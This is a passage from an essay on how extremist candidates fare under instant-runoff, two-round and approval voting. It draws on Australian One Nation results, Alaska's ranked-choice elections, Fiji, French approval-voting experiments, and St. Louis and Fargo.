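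Farrer may also have been a centre squeeze. When three candidates were left, Farley had 44.4 per cent, Milthorpe 34.4 and Butkowski 21.3. Brent thinks that Butkowski would easily have beaten Milthorpe and had an even chance against Farley. To beat Farley, Butkowski would have needed about 83 per cent of Milthorpe's votes. In Victoria six months later, the Coalition received about 81 per cent of other parties' preferences when it faced One Nation, so Brent's guess looks reasonable. But Butkowski was 13 points behind Milthorpe, and a top-two runoff would also have been between Farley and Milthorpe.

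Secret Harbour, an outer suburb of Perth, had been a safe Labor seat. With 80 per cent of the vote counted, One Nation had 39 per cent to Labor's 24.4 and the Liberals' 17.3, according to The New Daily's *One Nation claims victory in WA byelection* (2026).

### Why a fifth of the vote won so few seats

In South Australia, One Nation won 22.9 per cent of the vote to the Liberals' 18.9 and Labor's 37.5, according to SBS. But the Liberals won five seats and One Nation four, according to the final tally by the election analyst Antony Green. A proportional share for One Nation would have been about eleven seats.

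Preferences had little to do with this result. The Tally Room's *How preferences flowed in South Australia* (2026) found that the leader on first preferences won 45 of the 47 seats. In the other two, independents overtook a Liberal and a Labor candidate, so One Nation must have led in exactly the four seats it won. Plurality voting would have given it the same four if people had voted the same way.

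One Nation reached the final count in 31 seats and lost 27, all of them seats where it had been trailing. Votes transferred from Liberal candidates favoured it over Labor by two to one. In the seat of Hammond, One Nation led on first preferences, fell behind Labor as other candidates were eliminated, and won on Liberal preferences. About 80 per cent of votes transferred from Greens candidates went to Labor. Green warns that these figures don't reflect only Liberal and Greens voters, because an eliminated candidate's votes include those transferred from candidates eliminated earlier.

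The Coalition won a landslide in Victoria in November. One Nation ran a candidate in every seat, though it disowned one over social media posts that appeared to praise Hitler, according to New England Times Engage's *One Nation in Victoria managed a strong primary vote* (2026). It won more first-preference votes than Labor or the Greens, but both parties won more seats than it did.

Ellen Sandell, the leader of the Greens in Victoria, said that One Nation was getting no preferences because a large majority of voters had put it last. The Tally Room's *Did One Nation really not get any preferences?* (2026) calls that false. It examined 29 seats where officials had counted One Nation against one opponent, including many where One Nation was not among the final two candidates.

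| One Nation's opponent | Seats counted | Other voters who preferred One Nation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 14 | 50.4 |
| Coalition | 15 | 19.3 |

Preference flows explain most of the outcome. Against Labor, preferences split evenly, so One Nation wins if it is ahead before they are distributed. Against the Coalition, it needs a lead of more than 18 points if other candidates have 30 per cent of the vote between them. All of its possible wins in Victoria were against Labor. It was not a Condorcet loser across the state, because it could have beaten Labor head to head in many seats. In most places it lost because a more popular conservative was also standing.

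Victoria elects its upper house by proportional representation, and the projected result there shows how much the single-member seats hurt One Nation. MacroBusiness' *For some a One Nation triumph, for others a deep disappointment* (2026) reported on 6 December that the broadcaster ABC projected the party to win nine of the upper house's 40 seats, with five undecided.

### A measured centre squeeze in Alaska

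Alaska published the rankings on every ballot from its August 2022 special election for the US House, so researchers could work out each one-against-one result without relying on polls.

Alaska holds a single primary open to all parties, and the top four candidates advance to an instant-runoff election. One of the four withdrew, leaving the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, the former governor Sarah Palin and the businessman Nick Begich. Peltola had 40.2 per cent of first choices, Palin 31.3 and Begich 28.5. Begich came last and was eliminated. About half of his voters had ranked Palin next, 29 per cent Peltola and 21 per cent neither. Peltola beat Palin by 51.5 per cent to 48.5.

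| Pairing | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 52.5 to 47.5 |
| Begich against Palin | 61.4 to 38.6 |
| Peltola against Palin | 51.5 to 48.5 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner but came last. If about 5,200 of the people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated instead, and Begich would have beaten Peltola, the candidate they liked least.

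Many opponents regarded Palin as the extremist in the race. She was the Condorcet loser, meaning she would have lost head-to-head to either rival, and she lost the election because such a candidate cannot win a two-candidate final. With the same first choices, plurality voting would also have elected Peltola, and a top-two runoff would have had the same finalists. Begich was firmly conservative, and was a centrist only in the sense that he stood between the other two.

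### Has Alaska's system helped moderates?

The best evidence that instant-runoff voting has made it harder for extremists to win is the re-election in Alaska of Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator who had voted to convict Donald Trump at his second impeachment trial. In November 2022 she narrowly led the Trump-backed Kelly Tshibaka on first choices, by 43.4 per cent to 42.6, and won by 53.7 to 46.3 after most Democratic votes transferred to her. The political scientists Benjamin Reilly, David Lublin and Glenn Wright concluded from that year's Alaskan elections that the new system had favoured moderates.

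The open primary probably helped Murkowski more than the rankings did. In 2010 she lost the Republican primary to a more conservative candidate and kept her seat only through a write-in campaign. Under the new rules she did not need to win a party primary, and she would have won in November on first choices alone.

Alaska's 2024 elections give less clear evidence. Begich beat Peltola by 51.2% to 48.8% after Nancy Dahlstrom, the other leading Republican, withdrew following the primary. Republicans had learned to unite behind one candidate before the count, much as French parties do between rounds, and Begich was the more conservative of the two finalists. Coalitions of Democrats, independents and some Republicans took control of both chambers of the state legislature, but such coalitions had governed one chamber or the other before the reform, so they are weak evidence of its effect.

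Alaskans have twice voted to keep the system. They narrowly rejected a repeal in 2024 (Lopez 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*) and rejected another in November 2026 by 53.5 per cent to 46.5, on the unofficial count (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). The Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the governor's race that day with 50.8 per cent of first choices, so lower rankings did not affect the result. Critics complained of manipulation because two men named Dan Sullivan were on the Senate ballot.

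### The dispute over Fiji

Fiji adopted instant-runoff voting in its 1997 constitution to reduce ethnic conflict, after two coups in 1987. The American political scientist Donald Horowitz had long argued that ranked ballots would reward moderates in divided societies, because a candidate who needs second preferences from another ethnic group has a reason not to insult that group.

The crux is whether voters will cross the ethnic line. Suppose group A has 56 voters and group B has 44.

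| Candidate | First choices | After B's hardliner drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardliner, group A | 35 | 35 |
| Moderate, group A | 21 | 21 |
| Moderate, group B | 26 | 44 |
| Hardliner, group B | 18 | – |

A's moderate, with 21 votes, drops out next. If all 21 go to A's hardliner, the hardliner wins 56 to 44. If seven of them go to B's moderate instead, B's moderate wins 51 to 49.

An alliance of the main ethnic Fijian party and the National Federation Party, a moderate Indo-Fijian party, expected to benefit from the new rule but lost heavily in the May 1999 election. The Federation Party won nearly a third of the Indo-Fijian vote and no seats. The Fiji Labour Party won 37 of the 71 seats with about a third of first preferences, and its leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister. Armed nationalists took Chaudhry's government hostage a year later.

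Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman found that ranked ballots did not help moderates in Fiji's 1999 and 2001 elections. Most voters ticked a box accepting their party's official ranking, and the parties used those rankings to defeat their closest competitors. Labour traded preferences with a party that wanted a Christian state, at the expense of the moderate alliance. Fraenkel and Grofman also argued that ranked ballots help moderates only under special conditions, such as when enough voters rank a moderate from another ethnic group above a hardliner from their own.

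Horowitz replied that their model left out strategy, which is supposed to make politicians moderate. He also pointed out that Fiji's constitution reserved 46 of the 71 seats for particular ethnic groups, so candidates for those seats didn't need votes from other groups. He added that the winners in 1999 were a multi-ethnic coalition that had traded preferences.

The objection about reserved seats is sound, so Fiji was a poor test of the theory. But the prediction still failed there, because the preferences that parties did exchange often went to the less moderate side. The Lithuanian parties that allied with Dawn of Nemunas behaved similarly. Fiji dropped the system in its 2013 constitution.

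### American studies of ranked ballots

Researchers in the United States have studied how instant-runoff voting affects campaigns, the ideology of winners and who wins. The clearest results are about the tone of campaigns. In 2013, Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Kellen Gracey surveyed about 2,400 people in three cities with ranked ballots and seven similar cities without them. About 5 per cent of respondents in the ranked-ballot cities said that candidates had criticised one another a great deal, compared with about 25 per cent in the other cities. But the study compared different cities at a single time, and cities that adopt ranked ballots may already have had more civil politics.

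Arjun Vishwanath used a stronger design, comparing changes in cities that adopted ranked ballots with changes over the same years in cities that did not. He found no clear effect on the ideological make-up of city councils or on city spending. But American city elections are often nonpartisan and lopsided, which leaves little room for a new voting rule to make a difference.

Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune examined the ballots from 182 American ranked elections between 2004 and 2022 in which nobody had won a majority of first choices. They found only two in which a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat each rival one-on-one, lost. These were Alaska's special election and the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. In Burlington, the Democrat Andy Montroll came third, though he would have beaten both the Progressive who won and the Republican who led the first count. The city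 repealed the system the next year and has since brought it back.

Two failures in 182 elections is a low rate, but most of those elections had a clear leader or only two strong candidates. The simulations of polarised states described earlier suggest that failures would be more common with three strong candidates spread from left to right.

### Better or worse than two rounds?

Judging by seat totals, instant-runoff voting seems to limit extremists more than two-round voting does. Under instant-runoff voting, One Nation won 8.5 per cent of the seats in South Australia with 22.9 per cent of the vote, and in Victoria it has so far won about 1 per cent of the seats with 20 per cent of the vote. Under two-round voting, the National Rally won 15.4 per cent of the seats in the French Assembly in 2022 with a smaller share of the vote than One Nation received in either state.

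The comparison is misleading because the National Rally had led the first round in about 110 constituencies that year, nearly a fifth of the total, while One Nation led in only four South Australian seats. The National Rally lost about a fifth of the constituencies where it had led, whereas One Nation won all four of its seats under instant-runoff voting. Three seats where One Nation led with 35 to 40 per cent are more like the French contests, and it lost Blair but won Farrer and Secret Harbour. Three seats are too few to give a success rate, and two of them were by-elections, in which voters can protest without changing the government.

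On this evidence, instant-runoff voting has been about as good as a top-two runoff at stopping a candidate whom most voters reject, and no better at stopping one whom a large part of the mainstream right prefers to the left. It does better than a top-two runoff when several moderates divide the vote, as in Blair. In the South Australian seat of Finniss, the independent Lou Nicholson rose from fourth place to win, which would be impossible in a top-two runoff. The theorem that protects a middle range of positions assumes that voters are evenly spread, which they were not in Farrer, where the Liberal lost. Instant-runoff voting has a clearer advantage over the French rule, under which a third candidate who stays in the race can hand the seat to the leader.

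Compulsory voting and compulsory ranking also make Australia's record with instant-runoff voting look better. In Farrer, every valid ballot counted in the final contest between Farley and Milthorpe. In Alaska, about a fifth of Begich's voters backed neither finalist, and many Mélenchon voters did the same in the French runoff of 2022. A country that adopted instant-runoff voting without those two rules should expect results closer to Alaska's than to Australia's.

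## How do extremists fare under approval voting?

Pauline Hanson in Blair and Sarah Palin in Alaska both lost in a final count between two candidates. Approval voting has no such count, since the candidate with the most approvals wins. No country elects its national legislature this way, so the evidence comes from theory, experiments alongside French presidential elections, and elections in two American cities.

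### One hundred voters, counted twice

In the earlier four-candidate example, E would lose to every other candidate head-to-head, and C would beat every other candidate. The result under approval voting depends on how many candidates voters approve.

| Candidate | Marks if everyone marks one name | Marks if everyone marks two |
|---|---|---|
| L | 28 | 41 |
| C | 25 | 70 |
| R | 17 | 59 |
| E | 30 | 30 |

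If every voter approves two candidates, C wins easily and E comes last, because nobody outside E's camp ranks E first or second. If every voter approves only one, the count is the same as under plurality voting and E wins. So approval voting can elect a Condorcet loser, which neither a top-two runoff nor instant-runoff voting can do.

A runoff makes everyone who turns out choose between E and another candidate, but an approval ballot marked only for C does not help L against E. E's win is still fragile, because L would win by 31 to 30 if just three of the C supporters whose second choice is L also marked L.

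Approval voting can also defeat a candidate whom a majority likes best. Suppose 52 people prefer E and 48 prefer M, but ten of E's supporters also find M acceptable. If every voter marks everyone they accept, M wins by 58 to 52. A runoff could not stop E here, just as it could not have stopped the Islamic Salvation Front in the Algerian seats where it had a majority. Some people would welcome M's win because more voters accept M. But the ten E supporters who also marked M could have elected E by marking only E, and they might do so next time.

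### The case for approval voting

In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn (1978) compared the method with other systems that use one ballot and no rankings. They argued that it gives voters the least reason to misrepresent their views, and predicted that it would help centrists while still letting people support candidates further from the center.

One of their theorems shows that approval voting always elects the Condorcet winner if voters sort the candidates into acceptable and unacceptable and have no preferences within either group. This is because X beats Y head-to-head if more people accept only X than accept only Y. Those who accept both add one approval to each total, so the head-to-head winner also has more approvals. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser comes last.

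Real voters also have preferences among the candidates they accept. Fishburn and Brams (1981), in *Approval voting, Condorcet's principle, and runoff elections*, allowed for this by considering every sincere ballot that a sensible voter might cast. A ballot is sincere if, for each candidate the voter marks, they also mark everyone they like better. It is sensible, or "admissible", if no other ballot is at least as good in every situation and better in some. Under approval voting, an admissible ballot marks the voter's favourite and leaves out their least favourite.

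Researchers have proved that approval voting is the only system without rankings in which sincere ballots can always elect a Condorcet winner. Under a top-two runoff, sincere voting can instead lead to a centre squeeze. The researchers also found no case in which a runoff is certain to elect the Condorcet winner when voters may cast any admissible first-round vote.

These results may seem to offer more protection against extremists than they do. All the ballots that elect E in the first count above are sincere and admissible, so the theory allows E to win as well as C. The comparison with runoffs concerns electing the best-placed candidate, while the runoff's guarantee concerns preventing the worst-placed candidate from winning. The finding that a runoff never makes the Condorcet winner safe covers every admissible vote, including pushover votes, which seem to be rare in practice.

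Critics have long complained that approval voting would reward bland politicians. Brams (1988) addressed that complaint in *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?* and argued that approval voting tends to block a relatively extreme candidate who is the favourite of a plurality. This tendency depends on the other voters approving more than one candidate.

### What well-informed voters would do

The French economist Jean-François Laslier worked out how many names strategic voters would mark in a large election. According to Laslier (2009), in *The Leader Rule*, they need to know only which candidates are likely to come first and second:

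1. Mark everyone you prefer to the expected leader.
2. Mark nobody you like less than the expected leader.
3. Mark the leader only if you prefer the leader to the main challenger.

The proof is in an earlier working paper, *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006). A vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Laslier assumes a small chance that officials fail to record any given mark, so ties are possible but very rare. In a large electorate, any other candidate's most likely tie is then with the leader, and the leader's is with the challenger. Voters deciding whether to mark a candidate can therefore ignore that candidate's other possible ties.

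Suppose a first poll of the 100 voters records only their favourites, with E first and L second. Everyone then follows Laslier's rule, a second poll records their approvals, and they follow the rule again.

| Candidate | First poll | Second poll | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 28 | 53 | 28 |
| C | 25 | 70 | 53 |
| R | 17 | 70 | 47 |
| E | 30 | 47 | 30 |

E falls from first to last as soon as voters react to E's lead. C and R tie in the second poll, and the last column shows the result if voters expect C to finish ahead of R. If they expect R to lead instead, C still beats R by 53 to 47.

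In Laslier's model, a Condorcet loser cannot win if voters expect it to lead. Voters who prefer the expected runner-up to the expected leader approve the runner-up and not the leader, and everyone else does the opposite. If the expected leader is a Condorcet loser, more than half of voters approve the runner-up, who therefore beats the leader. By the same logic, if voters correctly predict the first two places and there are no ties, the winner is the Condorcet winner.

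If voters follow this rule, each marks exactly one of the top two candidates, so approval voting works like a runoff held on a single day. Unlike in an actual runoff, voters have to guess the finalists from polls, which can be misleading, as they were in France in 2002.

The rule also gives every other candidate the approval of the voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. If the Ifop runoff polls of November 2026 are right, and voters expect Marine Le Pen to lead and David Lisnard to come second, 53 per cent of voters would approve Le Pen, 47 per cent Lisnard and 43 per cent Édouard Philippe. Le Pen would win, as she would in a runoff.

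### Examples that break the theory

Laslier's result depends on the source of the uncertainty. He assumes that recording errors affect each candidate separately. If voters are instead unsure how many people of each opinion will turn out, the candidates' totals move together, since unexpectedly high turnout among people who mark both A and B raises both totals. This can change which ties are most likely.

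Núñez (2010), in *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting*, used a model of that kind to construct an election in which everybody votes strategically and a candidate ranked first by more than half of the voters loses. This can happen only if some of that majority also mark the eventual winner, as E's ten supporters did in the example with M.

De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2006), in *Approval voting: three examples*, found a case in which sophisticated voters cast no approval votes for the Condorcet winner. They also showed that insincere voting can be stable.

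Later work suggests that such failures are rare. Durand, Macé and Núñez proved that in large elections with three candidates, approval voting always has at least one equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner. When they simulated voters who adjust their ballots step by step, the Condorcet winner won virtually every time under approval voting, but not under plurality voting. The centrist also usually won under approval voting in the laboratory elections described earlier. None of these studies shows how people would vote if a real far-right party were on the ballot.

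### Approval ballots at French polling stations

French researchers have tried to find out by setting up a second polling station beside the official one. *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections* (Laslier, 2009) describes the first of these experiments, at the presidential election of April 2002. The team wrote to every registered voter a week beforehand. After people cast their official votes, the team invited them to fill in an approval ballot, with booths, envelopes and a ballot box like the real ones.

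Of those who had voted, 92 per cent took part in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and 76 per cent in five polling stations in Orsay, a university town near Paris. Ten of the 2,597 participants spoiled their ballots. Other teams repeated the exercise at later elections. In the table, "Le Pen" means Jean-Marie in 2002 and 2007 and Marine after that. The approval scores are corrected to represent France as a whole.

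| Year | Places | Participants | Names marked per ballot | Le Pen, official vote | Le Pen, approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Gy-les-Nonains, Orsay | 2,597 | 3.15 of 16 | 2nd, 16.9% | 4th, 25.1% |
| 2007 | Cigné, Louvigny, Illkirch-Graffenstaden | 2,836 | 2.23 of 12 | 4th, 10.4% | 7th, 13.9% |
| 2012 | Louvigny, Saint-Étienne, Strasbourg | 2,340 | about 2.6 of 10 | 3rd, 17.9% | 5th, 27.4% |
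| 2017 | Strasbourg, Hérouville-Saint-Clair, Grenoble, Crolles | 5,364 | – | 2nd, 21.3% | Last of the five main candidates, 26–31% |

The 2002 and 2007 figures come from *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (Baujard and Igersheim, 2010), the 2012 figures from *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2013), and the 2017 figures from *Approval with Runoff* (Delemazure, Lang and colleagues, 2022).

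The Le Pens ranked lower under approval voting in all four elections. In 2002 Jean-Marie Le Pen would have finished behind Jacques Chirac, Lionel Jospin and François Bayrou. In 2007 Bayrou would have won with 42.8 per cent, ahead of Ségolène Royal with 41.6 and Nicolas Sarkozy with 35.9. Polls at the time also suggested that he lost because of a centre squeeze.

### Correcting for the people who did not take part

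Few supporters of the far right volunteered for these experiments, and the places where they were held were not typical of France. In the uncorrected results from 2002, 14.6 per cent of participants approved of Le Pen. Correcting for these biases raised the figure to 25.1 per cent, so most of what the experiments show about extremists depends on how well the correction works.

The 2002 ballots were anonymous, so researchers had to estimate how each participant had voted officially. They gave each candidate a "lever", a number that measures how readily an approval turns into an official vote. At Gy-les-Nonains, Le Pen's lever was 1.2, Chirac's 1, Jospin's 0.7 and the Trotskyist Olivier Besancenot's 0.2. The estimated probability that someone voted for a candidate they approved is that candidate's lever divided by the sum of the levers of all the candidates they approved. For a person who approved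 Le Pen and Chirac, the probability of a Le Pen vote is 1.2/2.2, or 55 per cent. For a person who approved Le Pen and Besancenot, it is 86 per cent. Researchers could then give more weight to the ballots of groups that were underrepresented in the sample.

In 2017 participants said whom they had voted for, which made the correction simpler. But only 3 per cent of those in Strasbourg said they had voted for Marine Le Pen, compared with 21 per cent of voters nationally. That is about 32 people out of 1,055, and each of their ballots had to count about seven times. If Le Pen supporters who volunteer for an experiment differ from those who don't, for example by being more open to other parties, weighting cannot correct for the difference.

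There was also no campaign under the new rules. Participants knew their approval ballots would not affect the result, and parties had no reason to advise supporters on which other candidates to approve.

### How far support reached beyond the party

The corrected scores give a rough estimate of how many people who voted for other candidates also approved of Le Pen. If all of Le Pen's own voters marked Le Pen, the remaining approvals must have come from other candidates' voters. About 10 per cent of those voters would then have approved of Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002 and 4 per cent in 2007, and about 12 per cent would have approved of Marine Le Pen in 2012. The 2017 estimates, calculated the same way, allow a comparison with her rivals and are given as ranges across the four towns.

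| Candidate in 2017 | Official vote (%) | Approval (%) | Approval among other candidates' voters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron | 24.0 | 42–55 | 24–41 |
| Marine Le Pen | 21.3 | 26–31 | 6–13 |
| François Fillon | 20.0 | 27–39 | 8–23 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 19.6 | 41–46 | 26–32 |
| Benoît Hamon | 6.4 | 36–43 | 32–39 |

Baujard and colleagues distinguish "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings, from "inclusive" ones, who attract support across much of the electorate. They conclude that the two-round system favours exclusive candidates, while approval voting and methods in which voters grade the candidates favour inclusive ones. *Vote par approbation, vote par note*, another account of the 2012 experiment, finds that grading changed the order of the candidates even more than approval voting did.

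Exclusive candidates are not always extremists. In 2007 Sarkozy had the highest lever, well above Jean-Marie Le Pen's, and voters who approved of him marked only 1.33 other names on average. By the calculation above, about 7 per cent of other candidates' voters approved of him, not far above Le Pen's 4 per cent, yet he won the actual runoff. Mélenchon, whom many opponents call an extremist, did well under approval voting in 2017, mainly because supporters of several other left-wing candidates also liked him. Approval voting seems to penalise candidates more for isolation than for distance from the centre, much as the French two-round system penalised the National Front more than the Communists.

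An isolated candidate is not sure to lose under approval voting. At Gy-les-Nonains in 2002, Jean-Marie Le Pen tied with Chirac for first place in the official vote and came second on approvals, with 32.7 per cent to Chirac's 38.2. Of the 119 people who approved of Le Pen, 51 also approved of Chirac and only ten approved of Jospin. In the corrected national approval figures, Chirac led Le Pen by less than 12 points, compared with 64 in the actual runoff.

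The number of names voters mark matters more now that the National Rally is larger. If the 34 to 39 per cent who backed Marine Le Pen in Ifop's late-November polls all marked her, and a tenth of other voters did too, she would have approval from about 41 to 45 per cent. In the approval voting experiments, Chirac won with 36.7 per cent in 2002 and Bayrou with 42.8 per cent in 2007. Voters who oppose her could still beat her by marking several names each, and her lead in the polls would give them a reason to do so, but marking about two names each, as people did in 2007, might not be enough.

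Voters may also have become more willing to approve of Marine Le Pen. Baujard and Lebon (2020), in *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, found signs in the approval ballots that the barriers between political camps, and between traditional and populist parties, were already eroding in voters' minds. Before the 2022 election, researchers tested approval voting, grading and majority judgment, which ranks candidates by the median of voters' verbal ratings, on a representative online sample of 1,972 people. Macron won under all three methods. Under two of them, the candidates finished in much the same order as in the official vote, where Le Pen came second.

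Earlier experiments had usually produced a different order. The change may reflect the softening of attitudes to the National Rally that other surveys found. The earlier polling-station experiments may also have understated the party's reach, since their samples needed much more correction than a representative one. Voters in a parallel experiment at two Strasbourg polling stations were also unrepresentative. According to Voter Autrement (2024), the project that ran it, Le Pen won only 9.5 per cent of the official vote there, less than half her national share, while Mélenchon won 42 per cent.

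### Sending the most approved candidates to a runoff

A runoff between the two most approved candidates would restore the guarantee that a Condorcet loser cannot win. But people who approve of one candidate tend to approve of similar ones too, and Delemazure and colleagues warn that the finalists may therefore be nearly identical.

If the two candidates with the most approvals go to a final, they may be nearly identical. Two centrists would annoy voters elsewhere but keep extremists out, whereas two extremists would ensure that an extremist wins. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters approve both E and F, extremists from the same party, while 35 approve only M and 25 approve only N. E and F reach the final, although M would beat either of them by 60 to 40 if N's supporters prefer M. The final still prevents the election of a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to every other candidate one-on-one,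 but that doesn't help here because the winner has beaten the other finalist. In an ordinary two-round election, a party that ran two candidates would risk splitting its vote and missing the runoff with both.

Other ways of choosing the second finalist avoid this. One gives half weight to the ballots of people who approved the first finalist. If E goes through first, F's score falls from 40 to 20 and M reaches the final with 35. A stricter version ignores those ballots and picks the candidate with the most support among the remaining voters.

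These corrections make the final more varied, which can help an extremist reach it. Delemazure and colleagues show this for voters on a line, with most people near the centre and fewer towards the ends. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 10 and people approve every candidate within 1.25 points of their own position. The first finalist is the candidate closest to 5. The best position for the second finalist is also 5 if the rule takes the two most approved candidates, but 2.5 or 7.5 if it ignores everyone who approved the first finalist.

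The 2017 ballots from Crolles, a small town near Grenoble, had the same pattern. The two most approved candidates were Macron and Mélenchon, but the stricter rule would have produced a runoff between Macron and Le Pen, as in the real election. In the 2002 data, every rule the team tried selected Chirac and Jospin.

Delemazure and colleagues prove that any rule unaffected by adding copies of a candidate must sometimes elect someone even when there is another candidate whom every voter prefers. When the two most approved candidates go to a runoff, extra support can never make a winner lose, as it can in the ordinary two-round system.

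The Crolles experiment also tested whether the prospect of a runoff changes how people vote. Half of the participants voted on the understanding that there would be a runoff, and half that there would not. All five main candidates got more approvals from the group expecting a runoff. Fillon's score was 38.7 per cent in that group and 34.0 in the other, while Le Pen's was only slightly higher, at 31.4 against 30.3. People may approve more candidates when a second vote lets them choose between their favourites later, though the differences could also reflect who was in each group.

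### St. Louis and Fargo

St. Louis, Missouri, has combined approval voting with a runoff since 2021. In 2017, Lyda Krewson won the Democratic primary for mayor with 32 per cent of the vote, which practically decided the election because the city is so heavily Democratic. Voters adopted the new system in 2020. All candidates now run in a non-partisan primary in March, which uses approval ballots, and the top two face each other in April.

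| Year | Primary approvals (%) | Runoff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tishaura Jones 57, Cara Spencer 46, Lewis Reed 39, Andrew Jones 14 | Tishaura Jones 52, Spencer 48 |
| 2025 | Spencer 68, Tishaura Jones 33, Michael Butler 25, Andrew Jones 14 | Spencer 64, Tishaura Jones 36 |

The most approved candidate won the runoff both times. In 2021 the finalists were two progressive Democrats, the outcome Delemazure and colleagues warn about, although the close result suggests that voters saw a real difference between them. These elections don't show how the system treats extremists, because the only Republican, Andrew Jones, had little support, and voters approved only about one and a half candidates each, far fewer than in the French experiments.

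Fargo, the largest city in North Dakota, used approval voting without a runoff to elect its mayor and four commissioners. Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025) reports that voters adopted the system in a 2018 ballot initiative, after candidates had won seats on the city commission with small shares of the vote. Mayor Tim Mahoney won re-election in 2022 against six opponents, with approval on about 65 per cent of ballots. City elections there are non-partisan and mostly about local matters, so they provide little evidence about how extremists fare.

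State legislators ended Fargo's use of approval voting. Governor Doug Burgum vetoed a first bill to ban it as an infringement of local control, and the state Senate upheld the veto, according to iNFOnews.ca's *North Dakota governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* (2025). His successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a second bill in April 2025. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) prohibits both approval and ranked-choice voting, and changes the law on the self-governing powers of cities and counties to match. Mahoney said that people in Fargo had liked approval voting but that the city accepted the decision. Missouri's voters banned ranked ballots in 2024 but exempted St. Louis's approval voting system, and St. Louis is now the only sizable American city that elects its mayor this way.
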